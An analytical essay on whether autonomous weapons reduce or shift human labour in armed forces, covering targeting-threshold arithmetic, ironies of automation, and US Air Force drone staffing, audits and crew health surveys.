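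The last premise is that good data and clear judgment are scarce in war. Combat data are patchy, and the enemy falsifies them. Judgments about objectives and rules of engagement involve politics and morality, on which allies, officers and ministers disagree. Goldfarb and Lindsay conclude that forces using AI will need more people who can decide which data to collect, which predictions to make and what to do about them.

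They find a precedent in the history of weapons. Mechanisation automated action by moving troops and delivering fire, and digital networks later automated much of data collection. Each change increased the demands on another part of the cycle. For example, guided munitions allowed smaller forces to hit targets precisely, but somebody had to find those targets and coordinate the strikes, which required more elaborate headquarters.

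The third premise is conditional. In *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb model a choice between a safe action, which always has the same payoff, and a risky one, whose payoff depends on the circumstances. Working out the payoffs takes effort. Prediction and judgment are complements in this model only "as long as judgment is not too difficult". This is a problem for the military argument, which emphasises how difficult judgment in war is. A tired staff officer who finds the question too hard may hold fire whatever the software predicts, or approve everything. The stakes in war give people a strong reason to make the effort, but they may lack the time.

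### When judgment can be fixed in advance

People can automate a decision if they can specify in advance exactly which conditions call for which action. Goldfarb and Lindsay compare two kinds of medical diagnosis. Some diagnoses lead straight to a standard treatment, so a developer could build the treatment into the diagnostic program and leave the doctor little to decide. But patients with diabetes or depression differ so much that a doctor has to consider each case after seeing the program's prediction.

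The difference also affects who holds power in an organisation. If one judgment can cover many cases, leaders can make it once and machines can apply it to all of them. If each case needs its own judgment, authority has to spread to the people who see the cases. Combining the difficulty of judgment with the supply of data gives four situations.

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Judgment defined in advance** | Machines have the advantage, as in logistics and administration | Automation is risky, because the machine pursues a clear goal on poor information and may hit the wrong target |
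| **Judgment difficult** | People and machines work together, as in intelligence and planning | People have the advantage, as in strategy and command |

Missile defence at sea, as with Aegis, is close to the top left. The river drones seem to belong there too, but mud on the lorries can move them to the top right, and an early end to the crossing can move them down a row. A task can therefore change cells during a mission, and the machine may be unable to detect the change. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect enemies to cause such changes deliberately, by adopting tactics missing from the training data or by poisoning that data.

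The division of work can also shift towards machines. In the economic model in *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026), accumulating data improves how machines perform their existing tasks and extends automation to new ones. Years of drone footage could do the same for target recognition. However, military data usually go out of date sooner than civilian data, because enemies disguise their vehicles to confuse recognition systems.

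### A threshold that goes out of date

A small calculation shows what goes wrong when circumstances change and a setting does not. Suppose a weapon estimates the probability *p* that a vehicle is a valid target. Let *V* be the value of a correct hit and *L* the loss from a wrong one, with holding fire worth zero. An attack has an expected value of *pV* − (1 − *p*)*L*, which is positive only when

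*p* > *L* / (*V* + *L*).

With *V* = 10 and *L* = 90, the threshold is 90/100, or 0.90. A vehicle at *p* = 0.95 exceeds it, and attacking that vehicle has an expected value of 9.5 − 4.5 = +5.

Now evacuees enter the area in crowded vehicles of all kinds. A mistake could kill a dozen people instead of one or two, so *L* rises to 990 and the threshold should rise to 990/1,000, or 0.99. The same vehicle at *p* = 0.95 no longer passes, because attacking it has an expected value of 9.5 − 49.5 = −40. But the weapon still uses its stored threshold of 0.90, so it attacks. Its recognition software may be working perfectly, since the error is entirely in the stored judgment about how much certainty an attack requires.

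Somebody has to notice the evacuees, realise that they affect the drones, get the commander to reconsider and send the new threshold to the weapon. That might involve a military policeman at a checkpoint, a duty officer, the commander and an operator sending the threshold over a jammed radio link. A soldier aiming a rifle at the road would do most of this just by seeing the evacuees.

Any confidence threshold for firing implicitly puts a number on a civilian's life, though few commanders would do so explicitly and some would consider the attempt obscene. A threshold of 0.90 implies that a wrong hit is nine times as bad as a correct hit is good, and a threshold of 0.99 implies that it is ninety-nine times as bad.

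The evacuees can also make the prediction inaccurate. Suppose that, before they came, 19 of every 20 vehicles with a certain match score were military, which gave the 0.95. If four times as many civilian vehicles now produce that score, the proportion falls to 19 in 23, or about 0.83, but software calibrated on the old traffic will still report 0.95. A data specialist has to correct that figure, and the commander has to revise *L*. Either person can make their correction properly while the other overlooks theirs.

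Better prediction, however, can make the update unnecessary. If improved cameras raised *p* for that vehicle to 0.995, an attack would have an expected value of +9.5 before the evacuees arrived and +5 afterwards. The attack would be worthwhile at either threshold, so nobody would need to intervene for that vehicle. Better prediction therefore does not always increase the demand for judgment. *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) similarly shows that better prediction makes some kinds of judgment more valuable and others less. It also shows that people will delegate some decisions to machines even when human input would improve them.

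### The corporal as programmer

If judgment has to spread to the people who see each case, much of it will fall to junior personnel. Goldfarb and Lindsay adapt the idea of the "strategic corporal", the American general Charles Krulak's term for a junior leader whose decisions on a street corner can have political consequences. With AI, that corporal must also check whether the data behind a prediction are reliable and decide whether acting on it serves the mission. They add that the corporal should also be a talented hacker, because people have to "reconfigure and repair" the AI systems constantly.

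Automated laboratories offer a civilian parallel. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes how a robot may transfer the liquids while a technician loads plates, opens packages, replaces tips, moves samples and resolves faults. A failure that a person would correct without thinking can stop the whole process. Drones need similar attention from a ground crew, who must also deal with the weather.

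The idea of a hacker-corporal who rewrites software at the front is less convincing. Few armies recruit enough people with both soldiering and programming skills, and a corporal who changes targeting software in a trench may undo months of testing. American policy requires new tests after changes to a weapon, and sometimes new approval by senior officials. Armies may therefore leave serious repairs to a few engineers in the rear, while the corporal reports faults and waits for a fix. Humans would still do the work, but it would be far more centralised than the theory predicts.

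Automation could also create a lot of paperwork. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) predicts that forces adopting AI will build more formal procedures around it, and warns of "unmanageable administrative complexity" as an unintended result.

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) presents a newer economic model of why the remaining human tasks might matter more even if there are fewer of them. In the model, the qualities of the tasks multiply, so one bad task spoils the product. The title refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Suppose people do all ten tasks in a mission, nine of them at a quality of 0.9. Improving the tenth from 0.8 to 0.9 raises the mission's overall quality by about 0.04. If machines do the other nine at 0.99, the same improvement adds about 0.09, more than twice as much, and people have more time to spend on the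 tenth task. The model concerns the value of the remaining work and does not imply that there will be more workers.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

People may do their remaining tasks badly even when automation gives them more time for those tasks. Bainbridge (1983) explains why in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on factories, power plants and cockpits. Designers automate because they consider the operator unreliable, but they leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. These tasks can be an arbitrary collection that includes the hardest ones. Usually the operator has to monitor the machine and take over when it fails.

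Taking over from automation requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced plant operator changes a setting smoothly in a few steps, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects repeatedly. After years of watching a screen, an experienced operator can end up performing like an inexperienced one. Operators also learn how a process behaves by running it. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that the next generation would not have those skills.

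Even a skilled person needs to know what is happening. Manual operators used to come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone summoned by an alarm has no such preparation. If the river drones' link came back at half past five with a warning on the screen, the operator would have to work out where the drones were, what they had attacked and whether the brigade was still crossing before she could sensibly overrule them.

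Bainbridge cites research from 1950 in which even highly motivated people could not monitor effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Alarms help, but somebody has to notice when an alarm breaks. Operators who are made to write down readings can copy the numbers without taking them in. If the computer makes decisions faster and from more information than a person can handle, nobody can check each one as it happens.

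Bainbridge also suggests that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may require the greatest investment in operator training. Pfaff (2026) applies similar reasoning to military AI in *From Reliability to Fit*, a US Army War College commentary. He draws on the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues, who argue that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop paying attention.

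A more reliable machine can let fewer errors through even when its supervisor pays less attention. Suppose a machine errs once in 100 decisions and an alert supervisor catches nine errors in ten. One error in 1,000 decisions gets through. A machine that errs once in 10,000 decisions would let fewer through even if its supervisor caught none. Greater reliability makes the overall result worse only if attention falls faster than the error rate, or if the machine proved reliable in easy conditions and then meets hard ones. The second case is quite likely in war, because an enemy looks for the conditions in which the machine fails.

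The analogy with power plants has a further limit. Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown where stopping is simple and cheap, so that no operator has to rescue the system. A drone can often stop by holding fire and flying home. Her ironies apply most strongly where stopping is itself dangerous, as it is for a ship under missile attack or a brigade halfway across a river.

### The case for fewer people

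Automation has permanently eliminated many jobs. Telephone exchanges no longer employ rooms of switchboard operators, lifts rarely have attendants, and airliners that once carried a flight engineer now fly with two pilots. New work did appear around these machines, but each lift needs fewer hours of human labour than it did when an attendant rode in it. Goldfarb and Lindsay accept that technology destroys some jobs, and they expect full automation of many organisational tasks where data are plentiful and goals are clear. Much of an army's work is storekeeping, transport and administration, so their expectation applies to many of its personnel.

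Reliable machines also need less attention. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a factory trial. Before the trial, one operator ran a circuit-board machine, soldered motor cables and inspected the finished motors in a cycle of about 319 seconds. Soldering was the most demanding part of the job, taking about 163 seconds and needing continuous involvement. Once a robot did the soldering, the operator stepped in only periodically to load and unload, restart the machine and inspect motors, and faults added little extra work. Unlike a battlefield, however, a factory has steady lighting and no one trying to disrupt the work.

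People may not keep even the tasks they do better than AI. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) finds that AI is more likely to take over a step if it already performs an adjacent one. Handing work back and forth takes extra effort, so if software finds the lorry and guides the drone, a human check in between may disappear even if the person checks better than the software would. In the model in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026), a top job can survive while the less expert role that used to do the automated task disappears. An army might similarly keep its mission commanders but lose the junior operators it would have trained to replace them.

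The strongest argument that automation replaces human work is scale. A commander can make one judgment and load it into thousands of weapons. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a swarm of ten Ukrainian drones that attacked whatever its AI identified as a target in a preselected area. People chose the area once for all ten drones and could have done the same for a hundred.

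In a hypothetical example, autonomy saves labour only if the force is large enough. Suppose a piloted drone takes three hours of labour per mission, two for flying and one for upkeep. An autonomous drone takes two hours per mission for upkeep, recovery and faults, and the whole force needs another forty hours of planning, testing and data work, however many drones fly. If twenty drones fly one mission each, the piloted force needs 60 hours and the autonomous force needs 80. The totals are equal at forty drones, and at a hundred the autonomous force needs 240 hours instead of 300.

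But a commander who can fly a hundred drones may well do so. If she previously flew twenty with pilots, total labour has risen from 60 hours to 240, even though labour per drone has fallen from 3 hours to 2.4. This is the core of the economic argument, and it means both sides can be right, one about labour per drone and the other about total labour. A larger fleet also increases the harm a bad setting can do. If the outdated threshold were loaded into a hundred weapons and every drone met such a vehicle, the result would be a hundred attacks at −40 each.

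### Omand's change of mind

The threshold example assumes that a weapon follows a fixed number. Newer AI might instead work out what the commander would want as circumstances change, which would remove much of the updating. David Omand, a former director of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, came to this view after years of scepticism. In 2014 he chaired a University of Birmingham commission on drones, which concluded that nobody could program a lethal autonomous weapon for ground operations to comply with the Geneva Conventions. *Drones are here to stay but the government must do more*, an article he co-signed as the commission's chair, favoured a British diplomatic position against developing such weapons.

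In June 2026 he explained why he had changed his mind, in remarks that Engelsberg Ideas published as *Drone warfare with a moral code*. Generative AI and AI agents had persuaded him that a machine could learn to apply moral constraints, not just analyse a situation. Commanders would assign the weights it used to balance military effect against civilian harm, and confidence against time pressure. The software would log those weights, creating a record that a soldier's three-second decision under fire does not leave. Investigators could then examine the weights and hold the commander who set them accountable.

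In the road example, the commander could apply this idea by entering a loss of 90 for each civilian at risk instead of a fixed *L*. A weapon that detected eleven people in a vehicle would calculate a loss of 990 and raise its threshold to 0.99 without a message from headquarters. But it would have difficulty detecting people under a lorry's canvas. It would also miss changes in *V*. Once the last troops have crossed the river, stopping another lorry may be worth nothing, so the threshold rises to 1 and no attack is justified. A drone watching the road would not detect this change, because the information comes from the river.

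Omand expects human work to continue, because he wants the weights to remain adaptive and under human control, like rules of engagement, and people must therefore keep revising them. He argues from what such systems ought to be able to do and offers no trial of one. Castellanos-Jankiewicz objects that many AI weapons are "black boxes". A log can record the commander's weights exactly without showing why the software misidentified a family's van as a troop carrier.

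Software that interprets intent is also harder to test than software that recognises lorries. Pfaff points out that operators can, at least in principle, verify whether a machine identified a vehicle correctly. They cannot verify a plan or a forecast of enemy intentions in the same way, because luck can make a bad plan succeed or a good one fail. It is often just as hard to verify whether an attack still served the commander's purpose. An army that relied on software for that judgement would need fewer people to update thresholds, but more to debate whether the software had interpreted the commander's intent correctly.

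### Observations that would count against each side

The argument that automation complements human work by making people "more important" is hard to refute unless "more important" is defined. An army that hires more people could count as evidence for it, but so could one that dismisses half its staff, since each person who remains matters more. Testing the argument requires a specific measure, such as hours of labour per mission, total staff, the skill the work requires or the harm done when people do it badly.

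A sustained fall in total hours per mission would count against the claim that autonomy mostly moves work elsewhere, if the total included maintainers, data specialists, analysts, headquarters staff and contractors, and if mistaken attacks did not increase. Evidence that commanders seldom need to change settings during a mission, or that a small central team can keep thousands of weapons up to date, would also count against it. Bainbridge's argument would be weaker if operators who had never flown manually handled rare emergencies as well as veterans did.

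The substitution argument would be weaker if each new drone brought enough faults and exceptions to keep human hours per mission level as fleets grew. It would also be weaker if people close to the fighting made frequent corrections, because one preset judgment would then not guide many weapons for long. Omand's version would fail if weapons that interpret goals did no better than fixed rules in trials where the commander's purpose changed midway, or if people spent as many hours reviewing those weapons' decisions as they had spent updating the rules.

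A comparison of staffing before and after automation has to keep the mission constant. A force that buys autonomous drones and then covers three times as much road may employ more people in total but fewer per kilometre. The comparison also has to include maintenance staff, because a force that counts only operators will find a saving even if all of them have moved to maintenance jobs.

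## Records and surveys of remotely piloted aircraft units

The US Air Force has flown armed drones for more than two decades, and its records are probably the longest-running evidence of how human work changes when the pilot is no longer in the aircraft. The records concern the MQ-1 Predator, which retired in 2018, and its larger successor, the MQ-9 Reaper. They cover the crews and the maintainers, image analysts and instructors who support them. Work could shift to any of these support staff when a machine takes over the flying.

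### How one patrol works

The Air Force measures its drone service in combat air patrols, which it now calls combat lines. In each line, four aircraft usually take turns so that one is always flying for a particular region, counting the time it spends travelling there and back.

Two types of crew, often on different continents, share each flight, which the U.S. Air Force calls remote split operations. A launch and recovery crew near the theatre launches the aircraft by direct radio link, then hands it to a mission crew in the United States, who control it by satellite. The mission crew has a pilot, usually an officer, and an enlisted sensor operator who works the cameras. A mission intelligence coordinator supports them. A flight may last sixteen hours or more, so several mission crews take turns before the launch and recovery crew takes back control and lands the aircraft.

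The handover is necessary because the delay in the satellite link makes it unsafe for a pilot to land by hand, although the pilot can still circle a road. According to CSIS's 2021 brief *Rethinking the Role of Remotely Crewed Systems in the Future Force*, a signal takes about 540 milliseconds to travel from a ground station to the aircraft and back through a satellite 22,000 miles up.

Mechanics and munitions specialists have to be where the aircraft land, while maintainers also look after the control stations at home. Air Force Reserve Command describes a National Guard unit that mainly maintains those stations. Analysts at other sites receive the aircraft's video and pass anything noteworthy to the mission crew and the wider intelligence network.

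*Piecing the puzzle together, RPAs provide crucial combat air patrol capabilities* (Clausen, 2016) describes the series of people through whom the commander's intent reaches the crew. A joint commander's order passes down to a squadron operations director, who distributes the airspace plans, tasking orders and rules of engagement. The director's staff check that the weapons suit the mission and that the crew has trained with them, while others find a launch site, control stations and aircraft. An analyst briefs the crew on possible targets, local armed groups and terrain, and forecasters check the weather, which hampers these aircraft more than it does fighters or bombers. More than thirty Air Force specialties contribute to the patrols. Unlike the river drones, the crew can ask what the commander meant, both at the briefing and during the flight.

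### The people behind one aircraft

*Apples and Oranges*, an undated Air & Space Forces Magazine item evidently written before the Predator's retirement, put the staff of one Predator or Reaper patrol at about 170. Major Richard Johnson, an Air Force spokesman, told the magazine that a patrol by the Global Hawk, a larger unarmed aircraft that flies much higher, needed around 260 people. About 160 of them were image analysts, which left about 100 to fly, maintain and manage the aircraft.

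The Guardian's 2015 graphic *Staffing to operate a drone patrol of a single area* lists a patrol's staff by role. The entries add up to 212 people.

| Place | Crew | Maintainers | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch and recovery | 4 pilots, 4 sensor operators | 55 | | 63 |
| Mission control | 10 pilots, 10 sensor operators, 10 mission coordinators | 8 | 16 leaders | 54 |
| Image and signals analysis | | 14 | 30 in video crews, 12 in signals intelligence, 16 in weapons and tactics, 23 leaders | 95 |
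| Whole patrol | 38 | 77 | 97 | 212 |

CSIS counted 59 people at launch and recovery and 49 at mission control, which is close to the graphic's figures. Its total is 108 because it left out the analysts. The numbers 2, 26, 108, 170 and 212 can all be correct for "the crew of a drone", depending on what is counted.

The published staffing totals may count different people, so they cannot be read as a trend. An Air Force release, apparently from 2014, gave roughly 180 airmen per patrol for the period before 2009, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. The newest public figure appears to date from September 2023, when Lieutenant General Tony Bauernfeind, then head of Air Force Special Operations Command, said that one Reaper patrol took over 150 people, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFSOC Wants MQ-9 Reapers to Act As ‘Capital Ships’ For Smaller Drones*. He also said that the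 system's basic architecture had hardly changed since the 1990s. If his figure and the earlier 180 cover the same roles, staffing fell by at most about a sixth in some fifteen years.

### Why one seat takes ten people

Staffing one pilot's seat around the clock takes 8,760 hours a year, or 876 hours for each of ten pilots. A pilot who works forty hours a week for forty-six weeks works 1,840 hours, so each would spend nearly half of their working time at the controls and the rest on briefings, training and administration.

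General Larry Spencer, then the Air Force's vice chief of staff, said the service had been flying 65 remotely piloted aircraft patrols with resources for 55, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. At ten crews per patrol, those resources would provide 550 crews, and each would fly about 1,035 hours a year to cover 65 patrols. That figure is within the range of 900 to 1,100 hours that the Secretary of the Air Force and the chief of staff gave in the mid-2010s, compared with 200 to 300 for pilots of crewed aircraft, according to the magazine's *Help for the Crispy RPA Force*. They also described 13- or 14-hour days, six days in a row.

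The same multiplier applies to sensor operators and mission coordinators, so a task that occupies one more person at a time requires about ten more staff.

The fleet also needs crews who are not on the patrol roster. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *RPA Ramp Up* (2011) reported the same ratio of ten crews per patrol, but an estimated requirement of 1,350 crews for 65 patrols, about twice the 650 that the ratio implies. Three launch crews per patrol would account for another 195, and the Air Force's customary 20% margin for about 170. The remaining crews, more than 300, are probably instructors, test crews and people in staff posts.

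### A patrol is not a sortie

In February 2018 Lieutenant General Steven Kwast, who ran Air Force training, complained that it took ten people to fly one uncrewed aircraft, while a crewed squadron had a ratio of 1.5 to 1 (*AETC Working to Reduce Number of Airmen Required to Fly RPAs*, Air & Space Forces Magazine). He wanted more surveillance "for less people, for less money", according to *Air Force Wants to Decrease Manning for Its UAVs* (2018).

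Kwast's comparison is misleading. His figure of ten seems to be the number of crews needed to keep one patrol going, and a patrol uses four aircraft. That makes 2.5 mission crews per aircraft, or 3.25 with the launch crews. Kwast also said the number had fallen from 13 in the Predator's early days, but CSIS still arrived at 13 three years later by including the launch crews, so part of the drop may come from differences in which crews were counted.

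A crewed squadron's ratio also describes aircraft that spend most of their time on the ground. According to CSIS, a Reaper at its peak flew almost 1,500 hours a year, while crewed surveillance aircraft typically flew 400 to 800. Personnel for a Reaper cost about as much per aircraft as personnel for an F-22 fighter, but considerably less per flying hour. Keeping one seat occupied around the clock would take 35 pilots if each flew 250 hours a year, as is usual in crewed aircraft. Part of the difference arises because fighter pilots train so much for wars that rarely happen, so the drone does not account for all of it.

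CSIS also argues that image analysts do not belong in the comparison, because the same camera flown for the same hours on a crewed aircraft would produce the same pictures and need the same analysts. This is right, although General Atomics, which makes the Reaper, helped to fund the brief and benefits from the argument. But the argument applies only to the decision whether to put a pilot in the aircraft. A commander who wants to know how many people a new surveillance service will require has to include the analysts. The drones' endurance is also why there are so many hours of video to analyze.

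The savings per hour did not reduce the total. The U-2, a crewed spy plane, flew 16,000 to 17,000 hours a year from 2010 to 2017, while annual hours for the Global Hawk, which does much of the same work, rose to more than 32,000. Predators and Reapers together flew 385,000 hours in 2017, about six times the total for all crewed surveillance aircraft. Total labour likewise rose in the previous section's hypothetical fleet, although each drone needed less.

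According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Pentagon cut the Air Force's requirement from 65 drone patrols to 60 in 2015 and planned to have others take over some of the work. The Army was to fly 16 patrols using its own drones, and contractors were to fly about 10.

### The 2020 audit

*Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2020), a Government Accountability Office (GAO) report requested by the Senate Armed Services Committee, is the most thorough public examination of this workforce. From February 2019 to June 2020, auditors compared the Reaper force's recruitment and staffing with Air Force targets, examined bonus and re-enlistment records, and visited three operational bases. There they held 14 focus groups with 105 pilots and sensor operators, each of whom also filled in a questionnaire. Coders sorted 1,848 recorded comments into 43 categories.

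The staffing records cover the whole active-duty force, so they are stronger evidence than the focus groups. Unit leaders chose the focus group participants based on who was free between shifts, and GAO warns against generalising from their responses even to other people at the same bases.

| Group | Funded posts | People in post | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots, August 2015 | 1,168 | 908 | 22% |
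| Pilots, September 2019 | 1,652 | 1,320 | 20% |
| Sensor operators, September 2019 | 1,277 | 919 | 28% |
| Pilot instructors at the main school, September 2019 | 147 | 110 | 25% |
| Sensor operator instructors at the main school, September 2019 | 141 | 82 | 42% |

The Air Force gained 412 pilots in those four years, but the gap hardly narrowed because the number of funded posts rose by 484. The gap for sensor operators, which was under 10% in 2016, widened. The service met its recruitment target for pilots in one of five years and its target for sensor operators in none.

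The shortage of instructors helped prolong the other shortages. The Air Force had based the number of instructor posts at its main training school, Holloman in New Mexico, on a 2009 course of 49 training days, but by 2019 the course lasted 83. Even with every post filled, the instructors could have taught only 47% of the course. Contractors taught 53%, serving instructors taught 27%, and 20% went untaught. The school responded by suspending about 15% of the training. Squadrons short of crews had few people to send as instructors, so the school trained fewer crews than the squadrons needed, and the overworked instructors became more likely to leave.

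The evidence on retention is mixed. The Air Force offered pilots bonuses of up to $35,000 a year to stay. In 2019, 75% of eligible pilots who had previously flown crewed aircraft accepted, compared with 53% of those who had trained for drones from the start. Some pilots stay without taking the bonus, so acceptance is an imperfect measure of retention. Among sensor operators finishing a first enlistment, 35 of 84 reenlisted in 2017, and 77 of 120 did in the first part of 2019. New financial incentives introduced between those dates may explain the rise. However, senior sensor operators told the auditors that the bonuses were too small to matter, and a senior leader at one base said that contractors paid two to four times as much as the Air Force.

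In 12 of the 14 groups, people said they liked contributing to operations every day. But participants in 13 groups said shift work had harmed their family or social lives, and in 12 groups they said they had trouble getting enough sleep. Crews changed shifts every five to eight weeks, although the health team at Creech, a Reaper base in Nevada, said three or four months on one shift would let the body adjust. One participant described an internal survey in which people on night shifts slept three or four hours and then flew combat missions for eight to twelve hours.

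The Air Force already had a programme of more than 140 initiatives to improve these conditions, and in 2019 it claimed an "almost 90 percent solution". GAO found that the Air Force sometimes marked an initiative "complete" when one office had only passed the task to another. It counted a new Reaper wing as complete, although the wing did not exist. It also counted a plan to let doctors and chaplains into secure work areas as complete, although the medical staff and chaplain at one base still lacked clearance to enter.

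The Air Force had promised to give crews regular breaks from combat by 2024. GAO recommended that it adopt a measure of whether recruitment and retention together were producing enough people to do so, and that it recalculate how many instructors it needed. The Air Force partly accepted the first recommendation and fully accepted the second.

By May 2024, officials told GAO that they now used the same retention measures for drone crews as for other aircrew, and that high retention had given them enough people. They said they had finished a study of instructor numbers in 2021 but had not acted on it, because the number of crews to train had changed and they already had enough instructors. The officials' statements are not backed by staffing tables like those in the audit, and the Air Force has been too optimistic before. In 2016, its departing chief of staff expected the pilot shortage to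 be gone by the end of 2017 (Skowronski, *Reapers*, 2016). *For MQ-9 Crews, 2019 is Time to Reap Just Rewards* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2019) described pilot staffing as close to 100%, but GAO recorded a 20% gap that year.

Explanations for the shortage differ. General Herbert Carlisle, then the commander responsible for most of these units, told senators that demand had grown without the training and support to match, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Paul Scharre, the author of *Army of None*, told The Washington Times (2020) that the Air Force had ample time to fix the problem but chose not to, because it valued the mission less than fighting for control of the skies. Both attributed the shortage to how the Air Force managed its people, which another air force could do better with the same aircraft.

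### Attempts to fly with fewer people

Automatic take-off and landing can remove the need for a launch crew. The Army used it on its version of the Predator, while the Air Force continued to land its aircraft by hand. In July 2023, student crews at Holloman launched, flew and landed two Reapers at a distant base entirely by satellite, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Based on CSIS's figures, operating this way could cut three pilots and three sensor operators from each patrol, reducing its staff from 108 people to 102, though the mechanics would still have to be near the runway.

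In 2023, Bauernfeind reported that automatic take-off and landing, together with launch and recovery by satellite, had increased the Reapers' time on station by 35%, giving commanders more surveillance. In the same conversation, he said a patrol still had a staff of over 150.

He also wanted one crew to fly several aircraft. *Keeping the Human Involved*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reported that an earlier head of Reaper planning, Colonel Brandon Baker, had already imagined one pilot in charge of a fleet of small drones, with a human still deciding on air strikes. On 6 December 2023, a pilot and a sensor operator from Cannon Air Force Base in New Mexico flew three Reapers at once for about 30 minutes. They moved the circles in which the aircraft loitered and made a climb and a descent to simulate a surveillance mission. Ordinary control stations still handled the launches and landings.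 Six days later, the same wing released two small drones from a Reaper, which required an additional crew member to control them.

The test showed that a crew could take over three aircraft and manoeuvre them from one set of controls. The manoeuvres were planned and lasted half an hour, so the test did not show how a crew would cope on a night when two of the three aircraft found something at once. Defense One (2024) reported that by May 2024 the command was planning to repeat the exercise with more drones and to hand control to troops on the ground.

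If one crew could always manage three aircraft, the workforce would shrink by only about 9%. Three patrols need thirty mission crews, or sixty people. With each crew managing three aircraft, ten crews would be enough, saving forty people. By Bauernfeind's figure, the three patrols employ at least 450. The saving would be smaller if the Air Force kept spare crews for busy moments. But cutting forty operators might matter more than cutting forty other staff, because pilots are expensive and slow to train, and CSIS considers operators the part of the workforce that most limits how far a force can grow.

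### Surveys of distress

Wayne Chappelle, an Air Force psychologist, and his colleagues have conducted many of the health surveys of drone crews. In a 2014 paper in *Military Medicine*, they reported answers from 1,094 crew members, about half of those invited. About 11% had high levels of distress and under 2% had high levels of post-traumatic symptoms, both lower than in a 2010 survey. In another 2014 paper, the group reported that 4.3% of 1,084 operators gave answers that met the diagnostic criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder, compared with 10 to 18% of troops returning from deployment.

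The results of these surveys depend on who replies and how frankly they answer. The half who did not reply may have been the most exhausted or the least interested.

Otto and Webber (2013) avoided that difficulty by using medical records. They compared 709 pilots of remotely piloted aircraft with 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft who had deployed to Iraq or Afghanistan, from October 2003 to the end of 2011. The drone pilots had 25 new mental health diagnoses or counselling cases per 1,000 person-years, compared with about 16 for the pilots of crewed aircraft. After adjusting for age, time in service, number of deployments and previous mental health problems, Otto and Webber found that the drone pilots' rate was only 1.1 times as high (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 1.5). This result is compatible with no difference, or with a rate 50% higher among the drone pilots.

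Records omit people who never seek help. Health officials told GAO that drone crews often misreport how much they have slept, and crew members in one focus group said they feared leaving their colleagues to do the work. The same fear could keep a pilot from seeing a psychologist. It also affects pilots of crewed aircraft, so it may distort the comparison between the two groups less than it distorts the absolute rates. Otto and Webber studied only pilots, leaving out the sensor operators who keep the camera on the target and the analysts who watch the video.

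### Shift work or killing

Crews asked about the causes of their stress mostly cite working conditions. A 2011 study by Ouma, Chappelle and Salinas, summarised by GAO, lists long hours, low staffing, changing shifts, remote bases and uncomfortable workstations. The 2014 survey by Chappelle and colleagues produced a similar list. All of these conditions could also cause stress in other jobs, such as night nursing or air traffic control.

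Yet participants in 13 of GAO's 14 focus groups said that witnessing or causing violence was psychologically harmful. One said that an F-16 pilot drops a bomb and leaves, while a Reaper crew may watch a place for twenty hours, strike a person there and then examine the bodies to assess the damage. Chappelle and colleagues reported in 2018 that, despite the distance, crews reacted emotionally to people they targeted or protected, though GAO notes that selection bias limits that study.

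Both sets of answers can be true. Rotating shifts wear down nearly everyone on the roster, so they dominate a list of common complaints. A strike that goes badly may affect few people, but severely, and it would hardly show up in a ranking of everyday stressors.

Comparing groups with different duties makes the causes clearer. Otto and Webber's comparison helps somewhat, since both groups of pilots may have killed people, but they differed in hours, schedules and how closely they saw the results. Global Hawk crews are a more useful comparison because they also fly long missions by satellite, but their aircraft are unarmed. The New York Times reported in 2011 that an Air Force survey had found high operational stress in nearly half of Global Hawk sensor operators, about the same proportion as among Predator and Reaper pilots. This suggests that the work schedule is the main cause of ordinary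 stress, but it provides little evidence about trauma.

Exhaustion and the effects of killing need different remedies. Longer blocks on one shift and more crews would reduce exhaustion, but they would not help a sensor operator who had not realised that the job involved killing. Participants in 10 of the 14 groups said this had been true of themselves or others. To address that problem, the Air Force needs to tell recruits frankly what the job involves and make counsellors available. When the auditors visited Creech, a psychologist's post there had been vacant for nine months. Short staffing also makes the effects of killing worse, since a squadron with nobody to spare cannot easily give a crew time off after a bad strike.

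### Lessons for autonomous weapons

Maintenance is the part of this record most likely to apply to autonomous weapons, because a returning drone needs much the same mechanics whether a person or software steered it. Removing every pilot and sensor operator would cut 28 of 212 people (13%) in the Guardian's breakdown and 26 of 108 (24%) in CSIS's, which leaves out the analysts. The reduction could be much larger for a drone that destroys itself on its target, since it needs no recovery crew. Plans for newer uncrewed aircraft assume different staffing numbers.

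A weapon that someone has to watch day and night would need as many people as a permanent seat in a remotely piloted aircraft unit. The river drones fly for two hours, so an operator and a relief can supervise them. If the brigade wanted the road watched around the clock for a month, it would need several people to fill the supervisor's seat, and perhaps ten if the arrangement became permanent. Autonomy would then save operators only if each could supervise several weapons, and laboratory experiments suggest there is a limit to how many one person can handle.

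The Air Force's experience with demand may apply less widely. For years, commanders had wanted more surveillance than they could get, so they used every hour the drones could provide. CSIS expects other missions to have less unmet demand in peacetime. An army might keep most of its autonomous strike drones in storage until a war and train their operators in simulators. But in a war over a long front, the demand for strikes might be as hard to meet as the demand for surveillance was.

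Training would remain a bottleneck in any force that expands quickly, because the people who could teach are the ones the units need most. A data specialist who can retrain targeting software would probably be at least as attractive to private employers as a sensor operator.

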